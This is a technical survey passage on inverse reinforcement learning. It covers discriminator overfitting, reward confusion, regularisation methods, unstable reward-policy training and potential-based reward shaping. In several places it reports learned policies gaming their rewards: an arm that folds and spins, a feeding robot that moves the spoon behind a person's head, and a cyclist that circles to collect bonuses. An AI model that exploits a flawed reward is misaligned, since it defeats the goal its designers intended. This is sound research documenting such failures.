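Guided cost learning failed when its cost network received raw pixels. Finn and colleagues expected overfitting to be the main obstacle to learning costs from images. They suggested using computer vision methods that push the demonstrations and the robot's samples towards similar visual features.

Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, measured the overfitting directly. An Atari game has 28,224 input values per time step, compared with 376 for a simulated humanoid. At the time, reinforcement learning with the true score beat humans on 70% of Atari games, but no IRL method had reached human level on them. Tucker and colleagues trained AIRL with convolutional networks on eight games played by a trained expert policy. On the racing game Enduro, this baseline scored zero, the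 same as random play, while the expert scored over 400.

They then tested the discriminator on new games by the same expert and counted how often it attributed them to the learner. They took any rate above 50% as a sign of overfitting. Two changes lowered the rate:

- The discriminator trained on frames from several past versions of the policy, as in guided cost learning, instead of only the latest 1,024 steps.
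- An autoencoder compressed each image, and the reward network received only the compressed version.

On Enduro, reward networks overfit less with compressed input and 1,024 frames than with raw images and about 16,000 frames. But the larger dataset improved play more than compression did, so less overfitting on this measure did not reliably mean a better reward. The improved versions scored some points on Enduro, with policies that accelerated and stayed on the road but kept hitting other cars. On Catcher, a simple game about catching falling blocks, the best versions came close to the expert, and compression made no difference.

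Compressing images can remove details that matter to the task. Ordinary autoencoders often left the ball out of images of Pong, because a few pixels hardly affect the reconstruction error. Tucker and colleagues therefore had to design one that assigns each pixel to one of a few colour classes.

By 2026, IRL from Atari images worked better. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) report strong performance on two Atari games with the first Bayesian IRL method to train on raw pixels. The method learns a probability distribution over rewards, mainly by learning one over the optimal long-term values $Q$. If the demonstrations fit both "drive fast" and "keep the sky blue", a distribution can in principle give weight to both, whereas a single network would settle on one. The distribution can also help in choosing which demonstrations to collect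 next.

### Memorised block positions

Żołna and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to lift a red block from 100 demonstrations by people using a remote controller. They improved GAIL by ending practice runs early once the robot began to succeed, which keeps successes rare in the robot's data. This version scored about 165 out of a maximum of 200. When they added irrelevant blue and green blocks, it scored about 30.

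The discriminator had memorised the 100 starting arrangements of the blocks. Two further tests support this explanation. The policy did much better when the robot practised from the same 100 arrangements, because the discriminator could no longer use them to tell the robot's attempts from the demonstrations. When the researchers recorded 25 more demonstrations, the discriminator classified them as the robot's attempts, although it gave the original demonstrations probabilities near 1 of being demonstrations.

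Checking a discriminator on new demonstrations can reveal that it has memorised positions, but not that it relies on a feature all the demonstrations share. In another experiment, GAIL also performed worse when the expert's gripper was a different colour from the robot's. A discriminator that relied on the colour would classify every new demonstration correctly.

Żołna and colleagues also constructed the worst case by hand, a reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every robot frame. On the plain lifting task, the robot still reached roughly half the score of their best method, probably because the policy's training data included the demonstrations. With the extra blocks, it learned nothing. A policy can therefore improve under a reward that contains no information about the task, so its score is weak evidence that the reward it was trained alongside is good.

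### Rewards that pass the test and still fail

Training a new policy on the finished reward is a stricter check. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) did this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, with rewards learned from comparisons of two trajectories instead of from demonstrations. They generated trajectories by adding different amounts of noise to an expert policy, used the true reward to label the better one in each pair, and trained the reward network on 52,326 pairs.

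| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The policies earned high learned reward. In the reaching task, the policy trained on the learned reward folded its arm and spun, which earned 45.0 under that reward, compared with 3.4 for a policy that reached the target. Joint speed had a weak positive correlation with reward in the training data, and spinning produced speeds far higher than any in that data.

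In the feeding task, almost every trajectory approached the mouth from the front, and nothing in the training data contradicted a reward for a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth. The network learned that reward instead of one for a smaller distance, so moving the spoon behind the person's head scored even better than feeding them.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy but did not help with feeding, where the network had misused a relevant input. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for leaving the training data, but the policy exploited the penalty and did even worse.

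*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of failure "reward confusion". Unlike a network that has memorised its training data, a network with reward confusion generalises well to new data of the same kind. Methods that alternate between updating the reward and updating the policy would probably have corrected the spinning during training, but a new policy trained on the finished reward can still go wrong, as in the pouring task.

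### Penalties on how the cost changes over time

Before guided cost learning, IRL methods usually limited overfitting by penalising large weights. Finn and colleagues argue that this is often not enough for a neural network, because equally large weights can have very different effects on the cost. They penalised the cost's behaviour along a trajectory instead. The first penalty applies to demonstrations and samples, and favours a constant rate of change:

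$$g_{\text{lcr}}(\tau)=\sum_t\Big[\big(c(x_{t+1})-c(x_t)\big)-\big(c(x_t)-c(x_{t-1})\big)\Big]^2.$$

The penalty is zero for a trajectory with costs of 9, 6, 3 and 0, and $81+81=162$ for one with costs of 9, 9, 0 and 0. A network that has memorised demonstrated states tends to have narrow dips in its cost around them, and a trajectory that crosses a dip is penalised.

The second penalty applies only to demonstrations and is meant to make the cost fall steadily towards the goal:

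$$g_{\text{mono}}(\tau)=\sum_t\Big[\max\big(0,\;c(x_t)-c(x_{t-1})-1\big)\Big]^2.$$

As written, the formula only prevents rises of more than 1 per step. It suits tasks that end in a target state, such as placing a dish, but would make little sense for walking, where the same movements repeat.

Finn and colleagues removed each penalty in turn on the simulated reaching and peg insertion tasks. They ran each task with starting samples from a random controller and again with starting samples from a controller fitted to the demonstrations. The constant-rate penalty clearly improved the results in all four settings, and without it the arm never got the peg into the hole. The second penalty helped in three of the four.

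Initialising the network as the identity function and pretraining it on a hand-made cost map both give training a sensible starting cost. Finn and colleagues do not report separate figures for the identity initialisation.

However, neither penalty discourages a network from using visual features that stay the same throughout a recording. If the network makes the cost 10 lower in every morning image, that offset is constant along each trajectory and adds nothing to either penalty. Lighting, gripper colour and the positions of untouched blocks can all be constant in this way. The penalties suit the joint angles and positions they were designed for, but offer much less protection against overfitting with camera images.

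### The information bottleneck

Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, limit how much the discriminator can learn about each input. An encoder network turns the state $s$ into a mean and a variance, and the discriminator receives only a random sample $z$ from that Gaussian distribution, written $E(z \mid s)$. Training minimises the usual classification loss under a limit:

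$$\min_{D,E}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[-\log D(z)]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[-\log(1-D(z))]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(E(z\mid s)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)\Big]\le I_c.$$

The KL divergence is an upper bound on the information that $z$ carries about the state. Telling two equally common classes apart with certainty takes one bit, so limiting the KL divergence to less than one bit rules out a perfect discriminator. Peng and colleagues used $I_c=0.5$ for imitation.

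In the example with morning and afternoon images, the encoder could give the demonstrations a mean of 1 and the robot's images a mean of −1, both with a variance of 1. Each distribution then has a KL divergence of 0.5 from the standard normal, which uses the whole budget, and the best classifier is right only 84% of the time. Smaller variances can raise this to about 90%, but not to 100%.

A multiplier $\beta$ enforces the limit. The loss contains $\beta$ times the amount by which the divergence exceeds $I_c$, and after each training step

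$$\beta \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \beta+\alpha\,(\mathbb{E}[D_{\mathrm{KL}}]-I_c)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. The penalty grows while the encoder is over budget and shrinks when it is under. Fixed values of $\beta$ worked less well. Small ones gave the same results as GAIL, and large ones sped up early learning but led to worse final policies.

Peng and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on five movements, with a single recording of each. On a dance, the average error in joint angles was 1.31 radians for GAIL, 0.40 with the bottleneck, and 0.15 with the bottleneck and a gradient penalty. A hand-designed reward gave 0.20 on the dance but was better than both bottleneck versions on three of the five movements. Only the bottleneck version learned to run from a video. The video showed a synthetic scene, so it lacked the differences in lighting and background between real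 demonstrations and a robot's practice.

They also tested the reward itself by learning rewards with AIRL in two mazes, then training new policies on them in mirror images of those mazes. The table shows the average return and standard deviation over five runs.

| Reward learned with | C-shaped maze | S-shaped maze |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL | −15.3 ± 7.8 | −0.2 ± 0.1 |
| AIRL and gradient penalty | −9.1 ± 0.4 | −0.1 ± 0.3 |
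| AIRL and encoder without a limit | −25.5 ± 7.2 | 62.3 ± 33.2 |
| AIRL and bottleneck | −10.0 ± 2.2 | 74.0 ± 38.7 |
| AIRL, bottleneck and gradient penalty | −9.2 ± 0.4 | 156.5 ± 5.6 |
| Expert | −5.1 | 153.2 |

In the C-shaped maze, the gradient penalty alone did as well as the bottleneck. In the S-shaped maze, the random encoder gave most of the improvement even with no limit on information, and only the combination matched the expert. The state in these mazes is just a two-dimensional position, so the test concerns the smoothness of the reward and shows little about how the methods handle irrelevant inputs.

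### Gradient penalties and the large comparison

A gradient penalty limits how steeply the discriminator's output $f$ can change with its input:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(\lVert\nabla_x f(x)\rVert-k\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $k$ the target slope, usually 0 or 1. If a robot's state is within 0.01 of a demonstrated state and the slope is about 1, the log-odds of the two states can differ by only about 0.01. The network can no longer give a high reward to the exact demonstrated positions and a low one to positions right beside them.

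This protection is weaker for images. A 64×64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers. If the afternoon light shifts each of them by 0.1, the image moves a distance of $0.1\sqrt{12{,}288}\approx 11$, so a network with a slope of 1 can still change its log-odds by about 11, which is enough to separate the two sets almost perfectly.

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, compared seven ways of regularising the discriminator. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, choosing hyperparameters at random so that no method was tuned more carefully than the others. Each task had 11 demonstrations, and they kept only every twentieth state-action pair.

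Spectral normalisation, which limits the slope of each layer of the network, performed best overall. The gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay were slightly worse and about equal to one another. Dropout and weight decay are standard in supervised learning, but Orsini and colleagues had not seen anyone use them in adversarial imitation. Both methods needed unusual strengths. Dropout, for example, had to switch off half of the inputs and three quarters of the hidden units at random. On the four easiest tasks, which earlier papers had mostly relied on, the discriminator needed no explicit regularisation.

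Regularising the discriminator helped more with human demonstrations of opening a door and hammering a nail than with demonstrations by a trained policy. Smaller discriminators and lower learning rates also worked better with the human data, and hiding the expert's actions from the discriminator helped. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the people worked at a different speed from the one the robot had to use, which made it easy for the discriminator to tell them apart. Only these two tasks had human data, but the result casts doubt on the many papers that test only on demonstrations from trained policies.

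The scores again measure the policy trained alongside the discriminator. The study also used physical states as inputs instead of images, so it does not establish how well these methods handle visual marks.

### Specifying what is irrelevant

These restraints limit how much information the discriminator can use, but they don't specify what it should ignore. If lighting separates the sets more easily than movement does, a discriminator that can use only a little information will use lighting. Żołna and colleagues argue that strong general-purpose restraint can therefore make the problem worse. In their test, spectral normalisation improved GAIL slightly, but GAIL still failed when there were extra blocks. The discriminator has to infer the red block's position to give a useful reward, so no general limit on precision can hide the positions of the other two.

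Their method, TRAIL, adds information about what is irrelevant. It collects the first ten frames of every demonstration and every run of the robot. Almost nothing has happened by then, so a discriminator that can tell these two sets apart must be using something unrelated to the task. Let $G(s_E,s_A)$ be the usual objective that the discriminator maximises on expert frames $s_E$ and robot frames $s_A$, and let $\hat s_E$ and $\hat s_A$ be early frames. TRAIL maximises

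$$G(s_E,s_A)-\mathbf 1\big[\text{accuracy}(\hat s_E,\hat s_A)\ge\tfrac12\big]\;G(\hat s_E,\hat s_A).$$

When the discriminator does at least as well as chance on the early frames, the second term pushes it to do worse on them. On the task with extra blocks, TRAIL scored about 180, while a version of GAIL that differed only in lacking this term scored about 30. GAIL did better when its discriminator saw the images only through a fixed, randomly initialised network, which made irrelevant details harder to exploit, but it still scored clearly below TRAIL. It also needed random changes to the brightness, contrast and framing of the images, without which it scored only about 10.

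Early frames can't reveal identifying features that appear later in a demonstration, such as a person pausing halfway through. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) uses a more general penalty that favours features whose relation to the "expert" label stays the same across conditions.

### When more capacity helps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* provides the main case in which a very large reward model clearly helped. Its largest model has about 90,000 times as many parameters as its smallest. The table gives the share of trips in nine metropolitan areas on which the best route exactly matched the driver's. This time the rewards were trained with the team's faster ten-step planning method instead of full MaxEnt.

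| Reward | Parameters worldwide | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| One parameter per road segment | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Network plus one parameter per segment | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Training used 110 million routes, and car trips averaged about 100 road segments. That gives roughly 11 billion segment visits, or about 30 per parameter. On peg insertion, guided cost learning had 20 demonstrations of 100 steps to train about 16,000 parameters, or one demonstrated state for every eight parameters.

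The structure of the problem probably mattered as much. The drivers' routes and the planner's routes run over the same road map with the same features, so no input can mark a route as a demonstration. The planner also considers every alternative route, so if a road's reward is too high, the planner sends more traffic over it and training then lowers that reward.

The Google team also limited the effect of the extra parameters. All the models started from a hand-tuned formula that combined travel time with penalties for things like U-turns. The parameters for individual segments started at zero, and a small penalty on their absolute values kept them there unless changing them improved the fit to the routes by more than the penalty. Where data is scarce, the model therefore relies on the hand-tuned formula.

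Memorisation was also useful in this application. The training and test routes came from the same two weeks and the same roads, so a correction learned for one road in Nottingham improves later trips through the city. However, models trained on one region did worse in others, and the team decided against training in a small area and using the model worldwide.

Tien and colleagues tested larger reward networks without these advantages. They measured the distance between learned and true rewards with EPIC, which ignores harmless rescaling and shaping and is zero for equivalent rewards. On states like those in the training data, a network with three layers of 256 units was closer to the true reward than one with layers of 128 and 64 units (0.210 against 0.233). The larger network was further away on the states that a policy reached when it trained on the learned reward (0.707 against 0.598).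 With only 780 comparisons, larger networks led to worse policies. With 52,326, performance improved steadily with network size only on the feeding task.

Triest and colleagues' 2026 off-road results follow the same pattern, since their large cost network did well only when it also learned to predict the surrounding terrain. A larger reward model seems to help when there is evidence about most of the places a planner or policy can reach, and when the input doesn't reveal who made the recording. A few dozen demonstrations recorded by a camera on a robot arm don't meet either condition.

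Some recent robot systems therefore do not feed raw images to the reward network. In CRESTE and in the robot arms that Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues trained in 2026, a separate encoder processes the images, and the reward loss does not update that encoder.

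## Unstable training when reward and policy are updated in turn

Guided cost learning and its adversarial successors update the reward and the policy in turn, so each is trained against a version of the other that soon changes. The two can therefore cycle without converging, even with unlimited demonstrations and no irrelevant inputs.

### A reward and a policy that chase each other

Suppose 60% of drivers take the first of two roads. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy takes the first road, and let $w$ be the first road's reward minus the second's. In each round, the policy takes a gradient step on its expected reward, and then the reward takes a gradient step on demonstrated minus expected visits:

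$$p \leftarrow p + 0.5\,w, \qquad w \leftarrow w + 0.5\,(0.6 - p).$$

At $p = 0.6$ and $w = 0$, neither value would change. Training that starts from $p = 0.9$ and $w = 0$ never gets there:

| After round | $p$ | $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 0.54 | −0.28 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| 13 | 0.91 | −0.09 |

Whenever the policy passes 0.6, the reward is far from zero and pushes the policy further in the same direction. The reward then takes several rounds to change sign. If both updates used the values from the previous round, the circle would also grow by about 12% per round.

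Adding entropy to the policy's objective lets the reward and policy converge. For a reward difference of $w$, the MaxEnt policy takes the first road with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$. If the policy moves halfway to this value in every round, training converges to $p = 0.6$ and $w = \log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$, and near that point the error shrinks by about 14% per round. If the policy moves only 5% of the way, the error shrinks by about 2.5% per round. A slower policy therefore slows convergence even when the reward's step size is unchanged.

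Overfitting is a separate problem from this instability. Training circles in the example even though there is nothing to memorise, and the simulated arm in Tien and colleagues' experiment folded up and spun even though it was trained on a fixed reward. More demonstrations can stop a network from memorising block positions, but they won't stop the circling. Updating the reward more slowly can, though a slowly updated discriminator can still learn to recognise the colour of a gripper.

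### Rewards that favour staying alive or ending early

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found another fault, which is that the sign of the reward can encourage an agent to prolong or cut short an episode whatever the expert did. This matters in tasks where an episode can end early, for instance because a robot falls over or reaches its goal. The learning algorithm usually treats all reward after the end as zero. Let $D$ be the probability that the discriminator assigns to "expert". One common reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is always positive, so an agent that ends the episode gives up future reward. Another, $\log D$, is always negative, so an agent can reduce its total penalty by ending the episode as soon as possible.

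In their example, an expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of the steps on both routes, so $D = 0.5$ and the reward is 0.69. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the policy's, so $D = 2/3$ and the reward is 1.10. The step from 2 back to 1 never occurs in the demonstrations, so its reward is 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total reward is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the detour.

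A positive reward can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with one that always outputs 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward. They trained a policy on this constant reward on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. The policy used no demonstrations, but it reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and beat behaviour cloning.

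AIRL's log-odds reward can be positive or negative, but early in training it is negative at nearly every step because the discriminator easily recognises a clumsy policy. The agent may therefore learn to end the episode quickly.

The fix is to represent the time after an episode ends as a separate state, marked by an extra input, and let the discriminator learn a reward for it. An expert who finishes quickly spends more time in this state than a slower policy does, so the discriminator gives it a higher reward. In the three-state example, with visits discounted at the same rate, the expert's route now earns 70.0 in total and the detour earns 69.0.

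Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible, or push one block next to another. They used 600 demonstrations that people gave in virtual reality. With the always-positive reward and no fix, the arm failed completely, but the corrected version learned quickly. Learning the extra reward also helped when they used AIRL's discriminator.

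In maximum-likelihood training, by contrast, a policy that keeps falling over too soon produces runs shorter than the demonstrations, so the gradient update to the reward network's bias raises the reward for every step.

### Slowing down the reward

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) studied a single-loop method, ML-IRL, in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*. Each round improves the policy once, then takes one gradient step on the reward using one expert trajectory and one from the policy. Because the policy is not yet optimal for the current reward, its trajectory comes from the wrong distribution and the gradient is biased. A companion paper, *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (2022), notes that this gradient can be a very coarse approximation.

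The analysis relies on the fact that soft policy improvement closes a fixed fraction of the gap to the optimal policy in each round. Let $e_k$ be the largest error in the policy's soft $Q$-values at round $k$, compared with the optimal policy for the current reward $\theta_k$. Then

$$e_k \le \gamma\, e_{k-1} + 2L\,\lVert\theta_k - \theta_{k-1}\rVert,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the $Q$-values change with the reward's weights. If the weights move by the same amount $\Delta$ in every round, the error settles at no more than $2L\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $200L\Delta$ for $\gamma = 0.99$. A slower reward therefore means a smaller lag. Zeng and colleagues set the reward's step size to $\alpha_0/K^{1/2}$ for a run of $K$ rounds, and prove that the policy's average lag and the average squared gradient both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$. Four times as many rounds halve the bound.

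This was the first such convergence rate for nonlinear rewards, but the theorem assumes exact $Q$-values, while the experiments use a few steps of soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It also assumes that the reward's gradient changes smoothly with the weights, which is not true of networks with ordinary $\max(0,x)$ units. And it guarantees only that training approaches a point where the gradient is zero, such as the point where the two-weight network stalled with both weights at zero. The theorem guarantees the best solution only for linear rewards, where the likelihood has a single peak.

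*Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (2024) also makes one approximate policy update per reward step, but does not need exact $Q$-values or a transition model.

### Very wide reward networks

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, tried to rule out the traps that nonlinear rewards create. Their reward network has one hidden layer of $m$ units,

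$$r_\theta(x) = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m b_j\,\max(0,\ \theta_j^\top x),$$

where $x$ describes a state and action, and each $b_j$ is a random sign that stays fixed. In a very wide network, training can change the output by moving each unit only slightly. Few units then switch on or off, so the reward is almost linear in the weights and the likelihood is almost concave. Zhang and colleagues bound the departure from concavity by a term proportional to $1/\sqrt m$. They conclude that with enough units, a point with zero gradient is a global optimum.

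The proof also assumes that there are finitely many actions, that the distribution of states quickly stops depending on the starting state under every policy, and that the states visited are not too concentrated in any direction. The $Q$-network must stay within a fixed distance of its random starting weights and satisfy a technical condition that gives the planning problem a unique solution. Under these assumptions, one step of soft $Q$-learning per round is enough, so exact $Q$-values are not needed. However, the guaranteed rate is much slower, at $K^{-1/8}$, so halving the bound takes 256 times as many rounds.

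The theorem has two limitations for learned rewards. Because the output is an average over $m$ units, moving the weights by a total distance of 1 changes any reward by at most $1/\sqrt m$, or 0.01 for 10,000 units. The reward therefore stays tiny unless the weights move far, which weakens the argument that few units switch on or off. The global optimum is also only the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable, and the bound concerns the difference in likelihood. Different rewards can explain the behaviour equally well, so the bound does not show that the method recovers the true reward, although Zhang and colleagues describe their result that way.

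Their experiments don't meet the theorem's conditions either. They use continuous actions and a reward network with two hidden layers of 64 units.

### Limiting each change to the reward

A slow reward improves the likelihood on average, but any single step can still make it worse. The trust-region method of Chen and colleagues rules this out as long as the policy is exactly optimal before each update. They keep the old policy fixed and measure how much more total reward the expert earns than that policy under a new reward $r_\theta$. Call this quantity $\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta)$, including the policy's entropy. The update is

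$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_\theta\ \Big[\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta) - C\,\max_{s,a}\big|r_\theta(s,a) - r_{\text{old}}(s,a)\big|\Big].$$

They prove that the bracket is a lower bound on the true likelihood, up to a constant, and equals it at the old reward. An update that raises the bracket therefore cannot lower the likelihood.

With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the constant $C$ is about 2.7 billion. Applied exactly as written, the update never changes the reward. If the largest change in any reward is $\epsilon$, $\ell_{\text{old}}$ can rise by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $200\epsilon$ here, while the penalty is $C\epsilon$. $C$ always exceeds $2/(1-\gamma)$, so the best choice is to keep the old reward, which prevents the likelihood from falling only by leaving it unchanged.

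Chen and colleagues acknowledge that $C$ makes the updates too small, and their practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces it with an adjustable coefficient. PIRO measures the change in reward on sampled states and actions, raising the coefficient when the change is above a target range and lowering it when the change is below. Between reward updates, PIRO trains the policy for several rounds of soft actor-critic. PIRO no longer has the guarantee, so the evidence for it comes from experiments.

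Ghanem and colleagues limit changes to the weights instead of the outputs. Their update after each expert observation compares the gradients of the cost for one demonstrated and one sampled point:

$$\theta_i = \theta_{i-1} - P_i\big(\nabla c(\tau_i^{\text{demo}}) - \nabla c(\tau_i^{\text{samp}})\big), \quad P_i = \big[(P_{i-1}+Q)^{-1} + H_i^{\text{demo}} - H_i^{\text{samp}}\big]^{-1}.$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the cost, and $Q$ is a small fixed matrix that keeps the steps from shrinking to zero. $P_i$ acts as a step size that adapts to the curvature. With one weight and their starting values of $P = 0.01$ and $Q = 0.0001$, a curvature difference of +100 halves the step size to 0.005. But a difference of −100 changes it to −1.01, which gives a step in the wrong direction about 100 times the starting size. Their theorem derives the update formula but does not show that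 training converges. The size of $H$ also grows with the square of the number of weights, so their networks have only 16 units in each of two layers, or 128 units in one.

### Replacing the loop with regressions

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) removes the alternation between reward and policy updates. In the MaxEnt model, the reward $r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$ always reproduces a policy $\pi$ exactly, because the value of every state is then zero. Behaviour cloning, which is a classification problem when actions are discrete, therefore gives one valid reward. Every other reward that fits the policy differs from it by a shaping term.

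To pick one, the user states something about the reward that the data cannot reveal, such as "doing nothing earns zero". In general, this fixes the average reward in each state under some reference policy $\mu$ at a chosen value $g(s)$. The method, GenPQR, then solves

$$Q(s,a) = \log\pi(a\mid s) - g(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb E\big[Q(s',a')\big], \qquad a' \sim \mu,$$

by repeated regression, and the reward is $Q(s,a)$ minus its average under $\mu$, plus $g(s)$. The regressions evaluate a fixed policy, so nothing chases a moving target.

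Suppose 80% of drivers take a first road to a junction, where they split evenly between two exits, and the rest take a second road straight to the goal. Let the second road and one of the exits have a reward of zero, and ignore discounting. At the junction, both exits get $Q = \log 0.5 = -0.69$, so the other exit also has a reward of zero. At the start, the first road gets $Q = \log 0.8 - 0.69 = -0.92$ and the second gets $\log 0.2 = -1.61$, so the first road's reward is the difference, 0.69. Cloning alone gives a difference of 1.39, but half of that is the value of having a choice at the junction under the MaxEnt model.

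The paper bounds the error in the reward by the errors in the cloned policy and in the regressions, for any type of model. The bound gets worse when some actions are rare, because the method takes the logarithm of their probabilities. If an action has a probability of 1% and the classifier estimates 0.1%, the estimated log-probability is off by 2.3. The method also needs every action to have some probability in the data, which is not the case if the expert never makes mistakes.

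In a simulated world with known rewards, GenPQR had a mean squared error of 0.91 with 200 trajectories, compared with 2.60 for DeepPQR, an earlier method that relies on observations of a single reference action. With 2,500 trajectories and a more common reference action, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70. With 40 actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. However, both methods took their policy in the first comparison from AIRL, so their first stage still used an adversarial loop. The reference action's reward was zero in this world, but the user of a real system would have to guess it. The paper proves that the cloned log-probabilities are enough to compare policies in the training environment. The assumption about the reference action's reward matters when the environment changes or when someone wants to interpret the reward.

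### What the benchmarks measure

Three of these groups tested their methods on the same simulated robots using a single expert trajectory. The table gives the policy's return as a percentage of the expert's return in the same paper. It includes f-IRL, which matches the expert's state visits, because two of the groups ran it as a baseline and got very different results.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Ant |
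|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-IRL, run by Zeng and colleagues | 87% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| ML-IRL, run by Chen and colleagues | 91% | 97% | 87% | 91% |
| Zhang and colleagues' single-loop version | 91% | 100% | 97% | 83% |
| PIRO | 93% | 103% | 102% | 101% |
| f-IRL, run by Zeng and colleagues | 86% | 86% | 84% | 77% |
| f-IRL, run by Chen and colleagues | 10% | 0% | 4% | 17% |

PIRO has the best scores, and it beat ML-IRL on all four robots when Chen and colleagues ran both. But f-IRL did well in Zeng and colleagues' experiments and failed in Chen and colleagues', so the set-up can matter more than the method. The HalfCheetah expert's score also differed between the two studies, at 5,098 in Zeng and colleagues' and 12,266 in Chen and colleagues'. The Zeng and Zhang groups both left AIRL out of their tables because it performed poorly even after extensive tuning.

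The table omits Ghanem and colleagues' scores because they are averages over the whole of training. On Hopper, their method scored 0.80 of the expert's return and ML-IRL 0.65, but SQIL, which gives a fixed reward of 1 for expert behaviour and 0 for everything else, also scored 0.80. The result was clearer for a simulated radar chasing a moving target, where planning with MPPI on the learned cost earned a true reward of 925, compared with 423 for guided cost learning and 197 for AIRL. MPPI plans afresh from the current cost, so its score depends more directly on that cost than a trained policy's score does.

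All the percentages in the table describe policies trained alongside their rewards. Zhang and colleagues report no other test. Chen and colleagues compare a learned reward with the true one on a 7×7 grid, where the two agree closely. They also show that a lunar lander trained on a learned reward copes with added wind in most of the pictured runs. GenPQR's experiments measure the error in the reward directly, but only in a synthetic environment. Zeng and colleagues learned a reward from one simulated ant, then used it to train a new policy for an ant with disabled legs. The new policy earned 188, against 320 for a policy trained on the true reward.

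## Reward shaping: rewards that work only in the training environment

The pouring cost in guided cost learning failed because no sample had reached the places where it was wrong. A reward can also be right everywhere in the training environment and still fail in a new one. Such a reward mixes the expert's goal with the dynamics of the training environment, so it misleads a new policy once a wall moves or a robot loses the use of a leg. The theory behind this failure comes from reward shaping, the practice of adding bonuses to a reward to make learning easier.

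### Which bonuses leave the best policy unchanged

A shaping bonus can lead an agent to collect the bonus repeatedly instead of reaching the goal. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a 1998 experiment that rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards its goal but did not penalise riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, four positions lie in a row before a goal with a reward of 100, and each step has a reward of −1. If every forward step also gets a bonus of 3, a step forward and back gives a total reward of $(3 - 1) - 1 = 1$, so an agent can get more reward by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

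Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the bonuses that are always safe. They have the form

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and the potential $\Phi$ assigns any number to each state. If the potential rises by 3 from each position to the next, a forward step gains 3 and a backward step loses 3. The round trip then costs 2, as it did without the bonus.

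The proof takes one line of algebra. Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the equation for the optimal values $Q^*$, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on the right:

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big].$$

So $Q^* - \Phi$ solves the same equation for the shaped reward. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. The argument also works for the soft maximum of the MaxEnt model, where $Q$ and $V$ both fall by $\Phi(s)$ and the action probabilities $\exp(Q - V)$ do not change.

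Ng and his co-authors also proved the converse: any change to the reward other than adding a potential-based bonus or multiplying by a positive number can make the best policy worse in some environment. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had already found the safe form in 1975, and the 1999 converse relies on an assumption about the transitions. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that potential-based bonuses remain the only safe additive ones even when certain things about the transitions are known.

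The theorem implies that IRL cannot distinguish a reward from its shaped versions using demonstrations. This is harmless while the environment stays the same, but it can cause errors in a new environment if the network stores the bonus as a function of the state and action alone. If action $a$ in state $s$ always leads to $T(s,a)$, the stored bonus is $\gamma\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s)$, which depends on the old transitions. Under new transitions it is no longer a shaping term, so adding it can change the best policy.

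### Two buttons and a change of wiring

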